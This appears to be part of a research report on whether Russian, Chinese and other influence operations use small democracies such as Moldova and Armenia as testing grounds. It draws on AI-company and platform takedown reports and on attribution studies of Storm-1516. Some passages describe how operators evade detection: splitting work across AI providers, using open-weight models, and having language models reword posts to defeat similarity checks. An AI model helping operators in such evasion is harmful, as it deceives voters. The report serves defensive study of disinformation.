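The dates do not fit a trial in Moldova followed by a launch in Armenia either. Evrazia opened its Armenian branch in June 2024, four months before Moldova's referendum. In the summer of 2025, CCSCD found a fake opinion survey that collected Moldovans' political views and voting intentions, and an Armenian site with the same design and hosting service. CCSCD judged both to be part of one synchronised regional campaign. Whoever ran them was preparing for both elections at once, much as the SDA worked on its German and Armenian encyclopedias together.

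Evrazia could still have learned from Moldova, where the close 2024 referendum may have persuaded its managers that using money, churches and voters living in Russia was worth another attempt. But they kept using those methods in Armenia even after PAS won in 2025. A simpler explanation is that they used the tools they had wherever Moscow wanted a different government. Both countries were trying to move closer to the EU, and Russia had strong reasons to stop them.

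LibMod expects some of the methods used in Moldova to appear elsewhere in Europe, especially payments in cryptocurrency, AI-generated content and moves to less regulated platforms. Those methods could work in a large country. An operator preparing for an American election would learn little from Evrazia's methods, which would be much harder to export because they depend on large numbers of voters living in Russia, on churches with ties to Moscow or a quarrel with the government, and on people poor enough for a few hundred dollars to matter.

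## What takedown reports by platforms and AI companies show

Investigators who study one election can easily miss what the same operators are doing in other countries. Platforms and AI companies are more likely to notice, because an operator who targets both Moldova and the United States may use the same chatbot account or group of Facebook pages for both. If operations regularly started in small countries and moved to larger ones, their takedown reports should contain examples.

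### What each company can see

AI companies can see how an operation is prepared because their records include users' prompts, uploaded documents and sometimes an explanation of what the work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian propagandists who concealed their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their institutions and roles while chatting with Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic can sometimes ban operators before they have built an audience. But it can't observe an operation once it goes live, so its investigators rely on public sources and other companies' data to learn what happened next.

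Social media companies can see how content is distributed. Meta, for example, can tell which accounts run a page, what they spend on advertisements and how many people follow them. It removes networks that use false identities to mislead people, regardless of what they post or whether their operators are foreign or domestic. It doesn't see what operators type into another company's chatbot, so it usually has to infer whether they used AI from the finished text, pictures and videos.

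Platforms and AI companies sometimes investigate the same operation. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts that were promoting the "International Burke Institute", a fake think tank with an index that supposedly measured countries' sovereignty. Constantinescu (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI reviewed were copied from work published elsewhere. Acting on information from OpenAI, Meta removed 24 accounts and pages, which had spent about $6,400 on advertisements and attracted about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

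OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of influence operations on the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale. A Category One operation has stayed within one community on one platform, while a Category Four operation has reached mainstream media. Meta mostly reports follower counts.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

AI companies usually can't see how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without an outside company recording the prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives a rare account of such use, which OpenAI learned about only because one of the people involved also used ChatGPT.

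In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. Under the plan, fake accounts would attack her over immigration and the cost of living and accuse her of far-right leanings, while operators posing as foreign residents would email complaints to politicians. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

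The status report included a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI's search found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The campaign's most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of its YouTube videos had more than four. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In November a version of the hashtag in more idiomatic Japanese appeared, so the operators seem to have corrected their language while already running the campaign in Japan. Takaichi won a landslide election early in 2026, as Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) noted.

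The same user's reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", with 300 staff in one province and experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm those details. One update claimed more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 per cent) had received over 300 shares or comments. Its author had reason to impress superiors, so even these figures may be inflated.

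These files mention Taiwan more in connection with the suppression of pro-Taiwan views than with Taiwanese elections. The user described a harassment campaign that used more than 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan account on X, and the arrest of a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. OpenAI reported no operation against a Taiwanese election and no sign that the operators had tested the Japanese campaign in Taiwan.

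Operators can also divide their work between companies, so that each company sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain that used other companies' AI tools to make its videos. Careful operators are the most likely to avoid American chatbots altogether, so a well-run pilot operation could be missing from AI companies' reports even if its posts later appeared on Facebook.

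### Twenty operations and their targets

The table compares operations from reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published between February 2025 and September 2026. The earliest are in OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025), on Ghana's 2024 presidential election, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), from June of that year. Every operation concerned an election or supported or opposed a country's leaders, government or parties. The table excludes campaigns that mostly promoted a foreign power's general worldview or argued about a single policy, and any that only Google, Microsoft or TikTok reported. "Small" and "large" mean below and above the 20 million line, and figures for countries close to it are approximate.

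| Report | Operator | Targets | Use of AI | Measured reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Feb 2025 | Firm with offices in the UAE and Ghana | Ghana (small, 19 million) | Comments, articles | Unknown | Small only |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Philippine marketing firm | Philippines (large) | Comments, sales pitches | Category Two | Large only |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Russian | Germany (large) | Posts, translation | Category Two | Large only |
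| OpenAI, Feb 2026 | Chinese | Japan (large) | Memes, status reports | At most 108 views on Pixiv | Large only |
| Meta, Aug 2026 | Russian (Doppelgänger) | Germany, France (large), Israel (small), then Hungary (small) | Not specified | Meta blocked most ads before anyone saw them | Large first |
| Meta, Aug 2026 | Russian (SDA news brands) | EU and Ukraine (small and large) | Not specified | 1,300 followers | Both at once |
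| Meta, Aug 2026 | Russian (ANO Dialog) | Armenia (small) | Personas, videos | 9,600 Facebook and 10,400 Instagram followers | Small only |
| Meta, Aug 2026 | Russian (ANO Dialog and a PR firm) | Moldova (small), US, Ukraine (large), African countries | Not specified | 8,000 Facebook and 900 Instagram followers | Both at once |
| Meta, Aug 2026 | Israeli, for hire | Togo, Gabon, Angola (small), France, UK, US (large) and others | Automated comments | 32,500 Facebook and 248,000 Instagram followers | Both at once |
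| Meta, Aug 2026 | Russian | Hungary (small) | Fake news articles | 15,200 followers | Small only |
| Meta, Aug 2026 | Ukrainian living in Bulgaria | Moldova, Latvia (small), US, Germany (large) and others | Articles | 500 followers | Both at once |
| Meta, Aug 2026 | Russian | Moldova, Central African Republic (small), Ukraine (large) and others | Not specified | 64,600 followers | Both at once |
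| Meta, Aug 2026 | Iranian | Azerbaijan, Georgia, Armenia (small) | Images, videos | 23,600 Facebook and 77,200 Instagram followers | Small only |
| Meta, Aug 2026 | Iranian | US (large) | Some posts | 79,400 followers | Large only |
| Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Russian | Central African Republic (small) | Radio scripts, staff management | Category Four | Small only |
| Anthropic, Sept 2026 | French advertising agency | US, Brazil, France, DR Congo (large) | At least 8,913 articles | Category Two | Large only |
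| Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Turkish technology firm | Malaysia (large, 21 million) | Voter targeting, fake accounts | Category Two | Large only |
| Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Russian state media | Moldova (small) | Articles | About 2,000 views for one post | Small only |
| Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Domestic | Bangladesh (large) | Fake news stories | Category Three | Large only |
| Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Domestic | Kenya (large, 22 million) | Batches of posts | Category One | Large only |

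None of the twenty operations clearly moved from a small electorate to a larger one. Five worked in small and large countries at once, and one moved mainly from large to small. The other fourteen had targets of only one size, six small and eight large. Setting the line between small and large at 10 million reclassifies only Ghana. Excluding the three purely domestic operations, in the Philippines, Bangladesh and Kenya, also leaves no clear case of a move from small to large.

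The six operations that targeted only small countries could still move on to large ones. If all six did, the share of operations that targeted small countries before large ones would rise to 30 per cent. But ANO Dialog, which ran the Armenian operation, was already active in the United States in the same reporting period. Besides the editor who wrote about Moldova, other Russian state media staff used Claude to write for Latin American, African and worldwide audiences.

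The order in which an operation appears to target countries can depend on when a researcher starts tracking it. Doppelgänger was running advertisements in Germany, France and Israel by late 2024. It stopped suddenly in late January 2026, reappeared in March with advertisements aimed at Hungarian voters before their election, and returned to France and Germany in late May. The operators had brought to Hungary a method they had already used, mainly in larger countries, but a researcher who started in March would see a small country targeted before two large ones.

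### Operations in small and large countries at once

ANO Dialog, a non-profit that Moscow's city government founded in 2019, and a Russian PR firm ran a network of 144 Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and groups aimed at Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. The US Justice Department has linked ANO Dialog to Doppelgänger's early infrastructure.

The network's main tool was the opinion poll. In Moldova it invented a research institute and used it to distribute surveys, often with emotionally charged and leading questions. It then advertised the answers as if they were reliable statistics. In the United States it promoted Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president. The operators placed favourable articles about him on news sites that publish for payment, and bought advertisements for genuine Reuters and Politico stories. They also ran surveys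 at the same time asking whether Americans had a positive view of him.

This operation looks more like research than any other in the table. Operators can use a survey that runs alongside a publicity campaign to check whether the publicity is working. But for the American campaign, they surveyed Americans, as Chinese operators had apparently done before the 2024 presidential election.

They might still have developed the polling method in Moldova first. Meta does not give start dates by country, but the think tank GLOBSEC had already exposed the Moldovan institute. The institute may also have been behind the fake survey that CCSCD found in 2025. If dated records showed that the Moldovan polls came before the American ones, the table would have one small-first operation, or 5 per cent. Investigators would also have to show that the Moldovan polls were partly a trial.

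Meta's second example of an operation on several continents came from Israel and was probably for hire. It had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, many of them automated. The operators built a few main accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious groups or activists. To make these look popular, they used clusters of fake accounts that posted relevant AI-written comments. They used this method, which they called "Mother-Child", to criticise candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections and to spread partisan messages in Togo and Gabon. They also aimed a small cluster of bots at the New York mayoral campaign.

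Commercial firms ran five of the twenty operations. Such firms could plausibly spread methods between countries, because a firm can improve its product in one client's election and then sell it elsewhere. The Turkish firm in the table, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build a platform that used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. It also managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Users could set how many artificial views each politician should receive, and one request sought a million views for the prime minister's account. The software would need little change to work in another country with similar data. However, Anthropic names no later customer, and Malaysia's electorate is slightly too large to count as small in this report.

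A firm's choice of countries also depends on who pays. The French advertising agency LKM Company ran about 70 fake news sites and rewrote the same stories in opposite political directions for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had an interest in that conflict but could not identify them. It also could not identify the clients of an earlier firm that used Claude to direct more than 100 fake accounts. That firm's messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic had not confirmed a state's involvement, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Without knowing who the clients were,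 nobody can tell whether they intended these campaigns as trials.

### What companies choose to publish

Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. This selection makes it harder to test whether smaller democracies are proving grounds, because a company looking for novelty is more likely to publish the first use of a method than its reuse in a larger country.

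Companies also depend on outsiders who know the country. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. The operator, a Russian speaker, used Claude to write daily news scripts and staff contracts for a local radio station. The contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Without researchers who knew the station's history, the scripts might have passed for ordinary local journalism. Operations in countries with few such researchers, or in languages that company investigators don't read, probably go unnoticed more often.

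Large countries get more attention, which pushes the figures the other way. In Meta's cumulative record, which begins in 2017, the United States is the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France. The Social Science Research Council reproduces part of an EU threat report that gives a more mixed picture. It lists Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova, the Czech Republic and Côte d'Ivoire among the countries whose elections Russia targeted in 2025. Germany and Poland are large by the measure used here, and the other four are small.

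Meta also reports less often than it did. It published a threat report every quarter until May 2025. The next one, in December, covered two quarters, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) confirms the move to half-yearly reporting. This makes the reports less useful as warnings. In October 2024, before Moldova's presidential election, Meta announced that it had removed a network aimed at Russian speakers there, whose Facebook pages had about 4,200 followers, according to 112.ua's *Meta removed some accounts ahead of the presidential elections in Moldova*. Meta's report on the network that backed the Strong Armenia party came out in August 2026, two months after Armenians voted. A half-yearly report can also list operations from January and June together without giving their order.

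Some cases appear elsewhere, such as an operation in Poland and Belarus that Meta described in a separate filing under the EU's code on disinformation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) gives a running total of more than 40 networks since February 2024, but this includes scams and domestic surveillance as well as influence operations. Year-to-year changes in the number of published cases are therefore a poor measure of how much interference there was.

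### Small audiences and the idea of a successful trial

Five of the seven operations in the table with a Breakout rating were in Category One or Two, which means they hardly spread beyond the operators' own accounts. Meta's follower counts are higher in some cases, but followers can be fake too. In the Philippine operation, the marketing firm Comm&Sense posted thousands of comments that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or attacked his vice-president, Sara Duterte. None of the comments OpenAI found had more than single-digit likes, replies or shares.

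If these operations were trials of persuasion, most failed, because an operator cannot learn much about persuasion from posts that nobody reads. They could have taught the operators other things, such as how to automate production or how long a fake account survives. But Meta's detection systems look for suspicious behaviour and technical traces in many countries, so an operator could probably learn about those systems as easily in Germany as in Armenia.

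OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six accounts on X posted one each. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827 followers. The popularity of the account probably mattered much more than the use of AI. This limits the value of rehearsing in a small country, because an audience built in Moldova is of little use for reaching Americans.

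The largest real audiences in Anthropic's cases also came through existing outlets. The Central African scripts aired daily on a radio station set up in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. This operation was probably the most successful in the table, but it depended on owning a popular station in Bangui. Operators could copy the workflow elsewhere, but they would have to find new listeners.

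Low reach in takedown reports doesn't mean that all AI-enabled operations have low reach. Companies publish the operations they caught, often early, and they have an interest in showing that their defences work. A successful trial would more likely be among the operations they missed. DFRLab's *Foreign and domestic* (2026) found that Russian operations in Moldova gained a large amount of exposure on TikTok, X, Facebook and Telegram despite the authorities' efforts.

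At least some of the operators who tested messages did so on Americans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how a Chinese contractor's staff posed as Americans on X and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They uploaded a work report that recommended repeated testing of topics, formats and audiences on Facebook. A second group of Chinese accounts wrote about American tariffs in English and also produced posts for readers in Taiwan, Japan and Italy. One X account in that group shared images of Marcos that had already appeared in an operation about the Philippines, but OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection. Almost nobody responded to either campaign. Fake accounts aimed at Americans cost so little money that the operators could fail without much loss, and practising on a smaller country first would have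 saved them little.

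## How researchers establish who was behind an operation

Takedown reports often name an operator without publishing much of the evidence. That is a problem for the testing-ground claim, which depends on finding the same actor in a small country and later in a larger one.

Researchers usually begin by showing that a set of posts, accounts or websites belongs together. They then match the set to a known operation, look for the people or companies that run it, and try to find out whether a state directs them. The evidence tends to get thinner along the way. Anyone can check whether two websites share a server, but the case against an intelligence officer may rest on documents that only one newspaper or government has seen. Analysts therefore attach a level of confidence to each conclusion. High confidence generally means that good evidence from several sources points the same way. Moderate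 confidence means the conclusion is plausible and credibly supported, but another explanation remains possible.

An operation's name can suggest more certainty than researchers have. Microsoft coined the name Storm-1516 and has called the same operation Neva Flood since March 2025. A May 2025 study by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, treats Storm-1516 as a set of behaviours, tools, methods and resources that one or more actors use. Researchers who find Storm-1516 in both Moldova and the United States have therefore found the same methods and perhaps some of the same websites, but not necessarily the same staff or client.

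### Matching accounts and posts

DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections*, published with CivilNet in July 2026, is a good example of the early steps in attribution. It covers 45 campaigns against Armenia that researchers had already attributed to Storm-1516, so it tests how the parts of the operation are connected more than whether that attribution was correct.

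The investigators collected over 1,650 original posts on X from June 2025 to June 2026 and mapped more than 450 accounts. They linked accounts that had posted in the same campaign, then looked for pairs that had done so at least five times, since two strangers might both share one obscure story about Armenia but are unlikely to do so repeatedly. The busiest account took part in 26 campaigns and had published over 373,000 posts since May 2023, more than 325 a day. Almost 94 per cent of its posts from 2026 were reposts of other people's material.

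DFRLab also measured how similar the posts within each campaign were. A script weighted every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, by multiplying the term's frequency in the post by log(N/n), where N is the total number of posts and n is the number that contain the term. Rare terms therefore count for more, and a term that appears in every post has a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero. The script then calculated the "cosine similarity" of two posts, which is 0 if they share no terms and 1 if they are identical. DFRLab treated scores above 0.75 as a sign that accounts were posting from a template.

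Take two invented posts from a campaign of 100:

- "Mayor secretly sold village lake yesterday"
- "Mayor secretly sold village lake today"

Suppose that "mayor" appears in all 100 posts and that every other word and word pair appears in 10. Using base-10 logarithms, "mayor" then has a weight of 0 and every other term has a weight of 1. Each post has ten terms with a weight of 1, five words and five pairs. The two posts share eight of them, so their similarity is 8 / (√10 × √10) = 0.8, which is above the threshold. A local newspaper's "Village lake sold, mayor confirms" has eight such terms and shares four with the first post, so their similarity is 4 / (√10 × √8), or about 0.45.

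This method detects copying better than coordination. An operator could keep the scores low by having a language model reword every post, as Taiwanese researchers described. Innocent posts can also score highly because, as DFRLab acknowledges, journalists covering the same event use the same names and phrases. DFRLab translated 56 of the 529 messages into English before comparing them, which may have raised some scores slightly, since machine translation tends to replace varied wording with common phrases.

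The results are still fairly convincing. Six accounts posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns each, and they also stood out on the map of accounts. The texts were rarely exact copies, which DFRLab took to mean the accounts were coordinated but not fully automated.

### The audience for the Armenian campaigns

DFRLab examined the reach of fifteen of the campaigns in more detail. Their 475 posts had 149.5 million views, about 60 for every registered voter in Armenia. But 91 per cent of the posts were in English, and only two of the fifteen campaigns included any Armenian. The investigators could identify a country for 224 posts. Of these, 118 came from accounts in the United States and four from accounts in Russia.

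A campaign mostly in English is poor evidence of a trial on Armenian voters, because an operator can learn little about how Armenians react from posts written for someone else. DFRLab concluded that the main aim was to change how outsiders saw Armenia and its leaders. The operators also did not need Armenia as a subject to test stories on English speakers. According to the SGDSN report, Storm-1516 carried out at least twelve operations against the American election between April and November 2024, before any of these campaigns began.

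Other parts of the operation seem to have addressed Armenians. DFRLab studied eighteen Armenian-language news sites, and a trial on Armenian voters would be more likely to show up there than on X. However, DFRLab did not measure how many people read the sites.

The view counts also don't measure persuasion. The fifteen campaigns received about one interaction for every 850 views. A story about handing over Armenian territory had the most views, 24.1 million, but averaged 434 interactions per post, while one about Pashinyan's wife had 7 million views and averaged 751. Those interactions could have come from other amplifier accounts or from people mocking the stories.

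Before Hungary voted in April 2026, researchers at Clemson University identified a network of marketing accounts, many linked to Nigeria or other parts of Africa, that had moved from commercial promotion to politics. Seven of them also amplified the Armenian campaigns. This looks like transfer from one election to another, but both countries are small, and DFRLab says only that the same commercial infrastructure "could have been used" for both. Accounts for hire can work for several clients, so a shared amplifier is weaker evidence of a shared operator than a shared email address would be. DFRLab has moderate confidence that someone paid some of the accounts, based partly on an unconfirmed screenshot of a €100 offer to a French user.

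### Links between websites

People who build dozens of websites tend to reuse parts to save time, which leaves clues that the sites are connected. DFRLab ranked these clues by how hard they are to explain as coincidence.

| Strength | Examples | Why they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Shared tracking codes, author accounts or email addresses | They point to an operator's identity |
| Supporting | Shared server addresses, designs, page structures or images | Reuse is suspicious, but strangers can buy the same design |
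| Contextual | The same hosting company or popular software | Millions of unrelated sites have these in common |

The investigators grouped sites using only strong and supporting clues, and used contextual clues to reinforce links they had already found.

The eighteen Armenian-language sites gave the clearest result. All of them named their image files with short random strings from an unusual, restricted set of letters and digits, which none of the 43 other Armenian outlets in a control group did. The eighteen sites also shared 476 identical image files, and on 13 May 2026 the same picture appeared on fifteen of them within about 45 minutes. None of the sites used the naming pattern after that day. The sites had sixteen different designs, so a reader would have had little reason to connect them, but a single publishing tool probably supplied them all.

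Another group consisted mostly of English- and French-language sites. DFRLab included two that targeted other countries to see whether they matched the ones about Armenia. One of them, torontojournal.ca, had a page structure 88.3 per cent similar to that of armeniadaily.am, whereas unrelated sites typically score below 50. This is direct evidence that an operator reused a method across borders. DFRLab describes it as redirecting existing infrastructure towards a new target, which means the method moved to Armenia.

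The case for connecting this group to John Mark Dougan's network of fake news sites, known as CopyCop, is weaker. Almost all the sites used Fox, a commercial WordPress design, and DFRLab argues that a single shared design is typical of CopyCop. But VIGINUM had found that CopyCop's operators almost always chose different designs, probably to avoid detection. The network may have changed its habits after VIGINUM's study ended in March 2025, or it may have had several builders, but in either case the shared design does not identify Dougan.

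Three of the sites had Russian words in fluent Armenian sentences, including Russian stems with correct Armenian endings. One article also contained stray English and Chinese. This suggests automatic translation from Russian, which DFRLab suspects but has not confirmed.

The same tests found no meaningful links between the Turkish news outlets that had first published more than half of the stories. These are established outlets with their own audiences and politics. Storm-1516's amplifiers cited them as "Turkish media reports", but DFRLab did not establish that the outlets knowingly took part. The lack of meaningful links between them makes the other findings more credible, because it shows that the method does not connect every group of sites. DFRLab cautions that its website analysis alone cannot attribute even the connected sites to Storm-1516 or a named operator.

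### Who runs Storm-1516

Dougan is the named person with the best-supported link to Storm-1516. In May 2024 the French-language site infosindependants.fr published a fake interview claiming that Paris had renamed a bridge in honour of the Red Army. According to the SGDSN report, the site used the same server address as at least eleven others linked to Dougan, including one that advertised his business. VIGINUM traced 293 sites through shared details of registration, hosting and configuration. It considers Dougan responsible for registering and maintaining the network, and found that Storm-1516 used it for almost every operation.

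But the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created, also published material on Dougan's network, as did outlets tied to Russian intelligence. Finding a false story on a CopyCop site is therefore not enough to show who ordered it.

VIGINUM also found connections between Storm-1516 and Project Lakhta, Prigozhin's foreign influence organisation, better known as the Internet Research Agency. At least seventeen of the foreign news outlets that carried Storm-1516's stories had previously carried Lakhta's. In October 2023 Lakhta registered a site that pretended to recruit French volunteers for Ukraine's Azov battalion. Ten days later Storm-1516 publicised the site by releasing false testimony from a supposed recruit. VIGINUM argues that the two could not have done this without coordinating.

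The chain of attribution runs from Dougan to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), the Moscow think tank he joined in 2021, and then to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Documents that a European intelligence service gave to the Washington Post named a GRU officer, Yury Khoroshenky, as the operation's paymaster and coordinator. VIGINUM looked for independent confirmation and found a man with a very similar name in the programme of a 2022 Moscow conference, listed as the CGE's deputy director alongside Dougan and the centre's director, Valery Korovin. Leaked personal data for a Yury Khoroshenky with the same patronymic gave the address of GRU headquarters. VIGINUM still concluded that it could not confirm the direct involvement of Khoroshenky or his alleged unit, 29155.

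Governments have been less cautious. In December 2024, the U.S. Department of the Treasury stated as fact in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* that the GRU directed and financed the CGE's use of AI against the American election. The French Foreign Ministry said that Russia created Storm-1516 in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries implicated in the Storm-1516* (2025), published on the same day as VIGINUM's study. In December 2025, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador and said it was now certain that Russia had used Storm-1516 to try to influence that year's federal election (Connor, 2025, *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks*). The Russian embassy called the accusations "baseless, unfounded and absurd".

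Three days later the EU sanctioned Dougan. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (Council of the European Union, 2025) uses more guarded wording than Germany did in its case against the CGE, which commonspace.eu reported in *Germany accuses Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation campaign*. The table compares what each body says about each link.

| Body | Dougan | CGE | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of the Treasury | Does not name him | Directed and subsidised deepfakes | Directed and financed the CGE |
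| VIGINUM, in the SGDSN report | Confirms his involvement | Finds close ties, cannot confirm a direct role | Cannot confirm a direct role |
| German government, via commonspace.eu | Not mentioned | Has "reliable information" that it is behind Storm-1516 | Says it supports the CGE |
| Council of the European Union | "Publicly accused" of running CopyCop | Cites reports linking him to it | Cites reports linking him to it |

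VIGINUM and the EU both drew on earlier reports by Western authorities and investigators, so these four statements are not independent confirmations. The American and German governments may have their own intelligence, but outsiders cannot check it. The Treasury text does not mention Storm-1516 by name, so linking it to Storm-1516 requires other evidence about the CGE.

Later reports have mostly pointed towards the GRU too. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* describes a Bloomberg investigation that cites Ukrainian intelligence research. According to that research, Unit 29155 financed the network's servers and its tools for making AI videos. Ukraine is at war with Russia, which gives its agencies unusual access and a motive to accuse Moscow. An Economist article from April 2026, *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, describes Storm-1516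 as run by the GRU, in a sentence that cites VIGINUM. Two months later, VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, described it only as "pro-Russian" in an interview with IRIS (2026), a French research institute.

Leaked chats from the Social Design Agency also link the Presidential Administration to Storm-1516. An official there exchanged Storm-1516's reports with a contact whom gnidaproject considers very likely to be connected to the GRU. If that is right, two branches of the Russian state were involved in the operation. Overall, the evidence that Storm-1516 serves the Russian state is strong, and a GRU role is probable. It is much less clear who chooses the target countries, and that person's reasons matter most for deciding whether any operation was a pilot.

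### Romania's annulled election

The suspected interference in Romania's 2024 presidential election is harder to attribute than anything Storm-1516 did in Armenia, although its consequences were much greater. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round on 24 November with 22.9 per cent of the vote. Ten days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence and interior ministry files about the campaign. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, when voting abroad had already begun.

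PoliticsGeo's *Targeted Disruption* sets out the main allegations. More than 25,000 TikTok accounts supposedly boosted Georgescu, coordinated through Telegram channels linked to Russia. Investigators connected payments of $381,000 to Bogdan Peschir, a tech entrepreneur with suspected Russian ties. Computers in more than 30 countries attacked the election authorities' systems. Romania's domestic intelligence service reported that TikTok had flagged manipulation by accounts associated with Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

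PoliticsGeo treats Russian responsibility as proven, but these items do not prove it. A large number of coordinated accounts shows that somebody organised them, but not who. Attackers can route traffic through computers almost anywhere, so its apparent origin is a weak clue to who they are. Peschir's payments would be evidence of Moscow's involvement only if the money or instructions came from there. The Sputnik accounts are the most direct connection to Russia, but they don't show who ran the other accounts. PoliticsGeo also claims that Georgescu's support rose from 1 to 35 per cent in two weeks, though he won a much smaller share of the vote.

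Part of the online campaign turned out to have domestic funding. Influencers had posted videos describing an ideal president under a hashtag that means "balance and verticality", and supporters filled the comments with Georgescu's name. The declassified files compared this to an earlier Russian campaign in Ukraine. But later in December, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money to the National Liberal Party, then in government and with its own candidate. The party said it had paid for a general message about responsible voting and that someone had diverted the campaign to help Georgescu.

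The campaign resembled an earlier one in Ukraine, which seemed to point to Moscow, but the payments came from a party in Bucharest. This shows the danger of attributing a campaign because of its resemblance to another. The party's payment does not rule out Russian involvement, since a foreign operator could have diverted the campaign.

TikTok's own findings were narrower than the government's. The company said it had removed a small network that supported Georgescu, but it later told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts behind him. TikTok can see technical data that Romanian intelligence cannot, but it also had a strong interest in giving that answer, because in December 2024 the Commission had opened an inquiry into whether the company had done enough to protect the election. The inquiry concerns TikTok's recommendation system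 and its handling of political advertising, so even a ruling against the company would not establish who ran the accounts.

The criminal case against Georgescu may not settle the matter either. On 6 August 2026 Romania's High Court allowed his trial to go ahead (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu and mercenary leader*). He, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 other defendants are accused of actions against the constitutional order. Prosecutors say that immediately after the annulment, Georgescu and Potra discussed a plan to have people with military training turn protests in Bucharest violent (Mediafax, 2026, *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins in the case*). The trial opened on 9 September and resumed on 28 September (Nistor and Stoian, 2026, *Nou termen în dosarul de tentativă de lovitură de stat*). By then Georgescu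 was also under investigation in a third criminal case (Ionescu, 2026, *În ce dosare penale mai este vizat Călin Georgescu*).

The alleged plan for violence came after the vote that the court annulled. A conviction would show what Georgescu and Potra intended to do about the annulment, but neither a conviction nor an acquittal would establish whether Russia had organised the TikTok campaign.

Little of the known evidence involves AI. Romania's Constitutional Court mentioned the improper use of digital technology and AI in the campaign, along with undeclared funding. PoliticsGeo writes that the declassified files revealed systematic use of AI-generated content and deepfakes, but it gives no Romanian example. The specific allegations concern accounts, influencers, payments and cyberattacks, all of which were possible before generative AI. Romania is therefore a weak example of AI-enabled interference,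 even if Russia was responsible. French officials have nonetheless drawn on the case in preparing for their own elections.

### Why attribution does not reveal purpose

Researchers have found Storm-1516 operating in both small and large countries, so it meets the requirement that Romania does not. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) lists the American elections of 2024 and the German and Moldovan elections of 2025 among the operation's targets. Identifying the same operator in two countries shows that it could have applied lessons from one in the other, but not that it chose either country for that reason.

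Official accounts of the operation's purpose are mostly about its immediate targets. VIGINUM thinks the main aim is to discredit Ukraine's government, probably so that Western countries will stop their aid. The US Treasury says the Russian and Iranian organisations it sanctioned wanted to stoke tensions and influence American voters. Analysts infer such aims largely from what the operators post and whom they target. This evidence can reveal the intended audience, but an operation designed partly as a trial could use the same posts.

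A trial might also leave traces in public posts. The operators might show several versions of a story to comparable audiences, record which one worked best and then use it in a larger country. Researchers with accurate dates and enough examples could look for this pattern. The Armenian data do not show it. Accounts that post nearly the same text at about the same time help a story spread, but they do not allow a clean comparison between versions. However, DFRLab was not looking for experiments, and the operators could have compared whole campaigns by their view counts. Only internal records could show whether they did and how they planned to use the results.

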